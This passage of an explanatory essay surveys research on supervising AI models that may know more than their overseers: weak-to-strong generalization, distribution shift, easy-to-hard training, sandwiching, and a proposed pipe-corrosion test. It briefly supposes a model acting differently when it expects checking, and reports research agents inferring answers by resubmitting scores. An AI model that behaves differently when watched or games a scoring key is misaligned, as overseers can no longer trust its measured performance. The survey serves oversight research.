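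Tasks with quick results can also differ from tasks with slow ones. A leak in the first month may come from a badly fitted joint, while a leak after thirty years is more likely to come from corrosion. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes models that learned to predict indirect measurements from experiments on gene activity. In a different type of cell, two models' predictions still correlated with the measurements, at 0.36 and 0.40. At a different time after the start of the experiment, the correlation was only 0.06 for a more complex model, even though that model had done better on familiar data. The relationship between the inputs and the measurements had changed. This was a single case study, and the paper doesn't claim that the result is universal.

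Even within one game, a good record on familiar positions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that recent language models, given little opportunity to reason before moving, proposed illegal moves in at most 2.2% of familiar positions but in more than half of unfamiliar ones. More reasoning improved play in both, but helped more in familiar positions. A dedicated engine wouldn't make illegal moves, but KataGo's excellent record in ordinary Go games didn't reveal that it misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones.

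A model may also act differently when its input suggests that someone will check its answer, which would make its record on checked questions a poor guide to its answers on unchecked ones.

### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Researchers can imitate an unsettled question by hiding an answer that they already have. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this approach at OpenAI to study how people might train models more capable than themselves. A small language model stood in for the people:

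1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers.
2. The supervisor labeled new questions, making many mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This is the ceiling.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student performs better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

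performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student on 70% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
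| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the replies, without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

This gives the record view some support. If the 60%-accurate supervisor and the 70%-accurate student disagree on 20 of every 100 yes/no questions, the student must be right on 15 of those 20. So a model can be right when it disagrees with its supervisor, even on a task for which it was never given reliable answers.

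But the students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered on the language questions by about 15 points. The researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which nobody would have for a question that no result will settle.

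Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than the student models copied a small model's errors. The student models' training data also probably included human discussions of similar questions, whereas a model with superhuman abilities may have no such examples to draw on. The GPT-4 models in the experiment are now long out of date.

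#### When the questions change

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor learned from the same kind of questions that it later labeled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested a supervisor on unfamiliar data, similar to a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. Their supervisor had learned to classify ordinary photographs and then had to label distorted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

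The researchers got better results by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. The method needs at least one supervisor that is reasonably good on the new material, and on an unsettled question nobody would know whether there was one.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, instead changed the questions after training. They trained students to predict which of two chatbot replies people would find more helpful or less harmful, then tested them on ratings collected by other research groups. One student's small lead over its supervisor on familiar ratings was a poor guide to how the two compared on either of two unfamiliar sets. The student was 0.3 percentage points more accurate on the familiar ratings, 4.7 points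 more accurate on one unfamiliar set and 2.6 points less accurate on the other. All three sets were about helpfulness, and the student had been trained with a method the researchers designed to improve transfer.

The most impressive recent score comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days.

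The agents' best method also worked on math and coding, while another worked on math but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, which helped them in ways the researchers hadn't expected. For example, an agent could change its answer to one question and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose. This works only if someone has an answer key. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data, as they did with the math and coding questions. The agents needed results to find their methods, but a method that proved reliable on many new tasks could later be useful where no results exist.

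### From easy questions to hard ones

If people can settle only the easy questions, developers may have to train on those and hope that the model also improves on the hard ones. Earlier studies of this *easy-to-hard generalization* disagreed. One from 2024 found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, even on hard tests.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six tests by how thousands of language models had done on them, and divided each test into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most at neighboring levels and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. If the difference was large enough, training could make a model worse than before. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which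 is small by current standards, so newer models may do better.

This kind of training can raise a model's score on easy questions more than on hard ones. Someone who sees only the results on easy questions would then overestimate how much the model has improved on hard ones.

People are also poor at choosing questions that are easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to how hard questions were for the models. An expert who believes that a model has succeeded on the harder questions in a subject may be wrong about which questions are harder for the model.

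Hard examples can be worth the effort of obtaining them. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation model used the right technical terms 78.7% of the time after training on easy examples, and 89.9% after training on the same number of hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of that gain. If the same holds elsewhere, a company that can settle only a few disputes should include some of the hardest.

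Problems can differ in form as well as difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that models trained on simple planning problems usually improved on more complex ones. When the researchers kept the procedure but presented it in a different form, the gain was close to zero or negative.

#### Training without any answers

Some training methods use no correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct answers on tests of common misconceptions and school math. It also worked better than training on the preferences of paid raters.

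Canavan and colleagues suspected that such tests were too easy, and built harder ones for these methods and for easy-to-hard training. In one test, the methods had to separate true political statements from false ones, but most separated liberal statements from conservative ones instead. Some other tests contained hardly any examples of the malicious code the methods were supposed to find, and others mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

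These experiments used older open models, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first. The political test is still a serious warning for anyone who relies on consistency, because a model that sorts statements by political side can give consistent answers.

### Putting the model between novices and experts

Unlike all these experiments, *sandwiching* experiments include the person who has to decide whether to trust the model. Non-experts work with a model that knows more about the subject than they do, using the supervision method the researchers want to test. Experts don't help during the work, but they grade the outcome afterward. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Cotra proposed the technique in 2021, and Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019.

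According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the main measure is the difference between what the model achieves under non-expert and expert supervision. If the difference is small, the non-experts have gotten good work from a model they couldn't have checked alone.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people question a chatbot before answering difficult questions themselves. The researchers describe this very simple method as working "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes the result as people doing better with the model than either did alone. The participants, who were not experts, could therefore improve on the unreliable model's answers.

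Sandwiching tests supervision more realistically than weak-to-strong training does, because the supervisor is a person who can ask questions. But it depends on the experts' grades being correct. In a contested judgment, the experts are one side of the dispute, so their grades can't settle it. Researchers could instead use questions whose results arrive later, and grade the answers against those results. They could then compare people who always follow the model, people who always follow the experts, and people who question both.

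### A fairer test of the argument

The company could test the supplier's argument on its own pipes:

1. The program and the engineers each record a judgment, a probability and their reasons before seeing the other's. An analyst also records the version of the program.
2. Before anyone digs, they agree on what will count as badly corroded, who will measure it, and how to score borderline cases.
3. The analyst keeps every case, including those that never get a result, and notes why the result is missing.
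4. When results arrive, the analyst scores the disagreements separately from the cases on which both sides agree.
5. The analyst compares disputes that were settled quickly with those that took years.
6. The company digs up a random sample of the disputed pipes that it would otherwise have left in the ground.

The fifth step needs more cases than most companies will have. Each group needs about 150 disputes for the difference between 80% and 70% correct judgments to be twice its standard error. A drop may occur because the program is worse at slow questions or because the engineers are better at them, so the analyst should report both sides' error rates. Comparing only disputes judged by the same version of the program avoids mistaking an upgrade for an effect of time.

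Random digging is the most valuable step, because it tests the second premise directly. If the company digs up 50 disputed pipes chosen at random and the program is right about all of them, the 6% bound applies to the disputed pipes still in the ground. Fifty pipes that burst would be much weaker evidence, since they may differ from the pipes that don't.

#### How the three views would read the results

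Suppose the program is right in 80% of disputes settled within a month, 70% of those settled after a year and 60% of those settled after five years. A supporter of the record view would still follow the program, because it is right more often than the engineers in every group. A sceptic would reply that nobody knows whether the decline continues, and that if it did, the engineers would be right more often at longer delays. A supporter of the conditional view would look for the kinds of dispute in which the engineers had become more accurate, and make exceptions for those.

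If the share stayed at 80% in every group, the argument from the record would be much stronger. A sceptic could reasonably accept it for disputes that lack a result only because digging is slow or expensive. She could still reject it for questions where inspecting pipes can't show whether the program is right, such as whether the company should replace pipes in the poorest district first.

If the program were right about 45 of the 50 pipes in the random sample, a sceptic would have little reason to doubt its judgments about the company's other disputed pipes. If it were right about only 20, there would be more reason to trust the engineers even on the record view, however well the program had done on pumps. On the conditional view, some deference to the program would be justified in the first case, but an engineer who had measured the thickness of a particular pipe could still overrule it.

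For some questions, no amount of money will get a company a result. It can dig up a pipe to see whether it is corroded, but if it replaces a pipe or a pump early, it can't find out how long the old one would have lasted. Where a burst would do little harm, the company can leave a few of the disputed pipes, chosen at random, in place and watch them. It can't responsibly run that test on a pipe that would flood a hospital if it burst, so the manager has to decide how far the results from safer streets apply.
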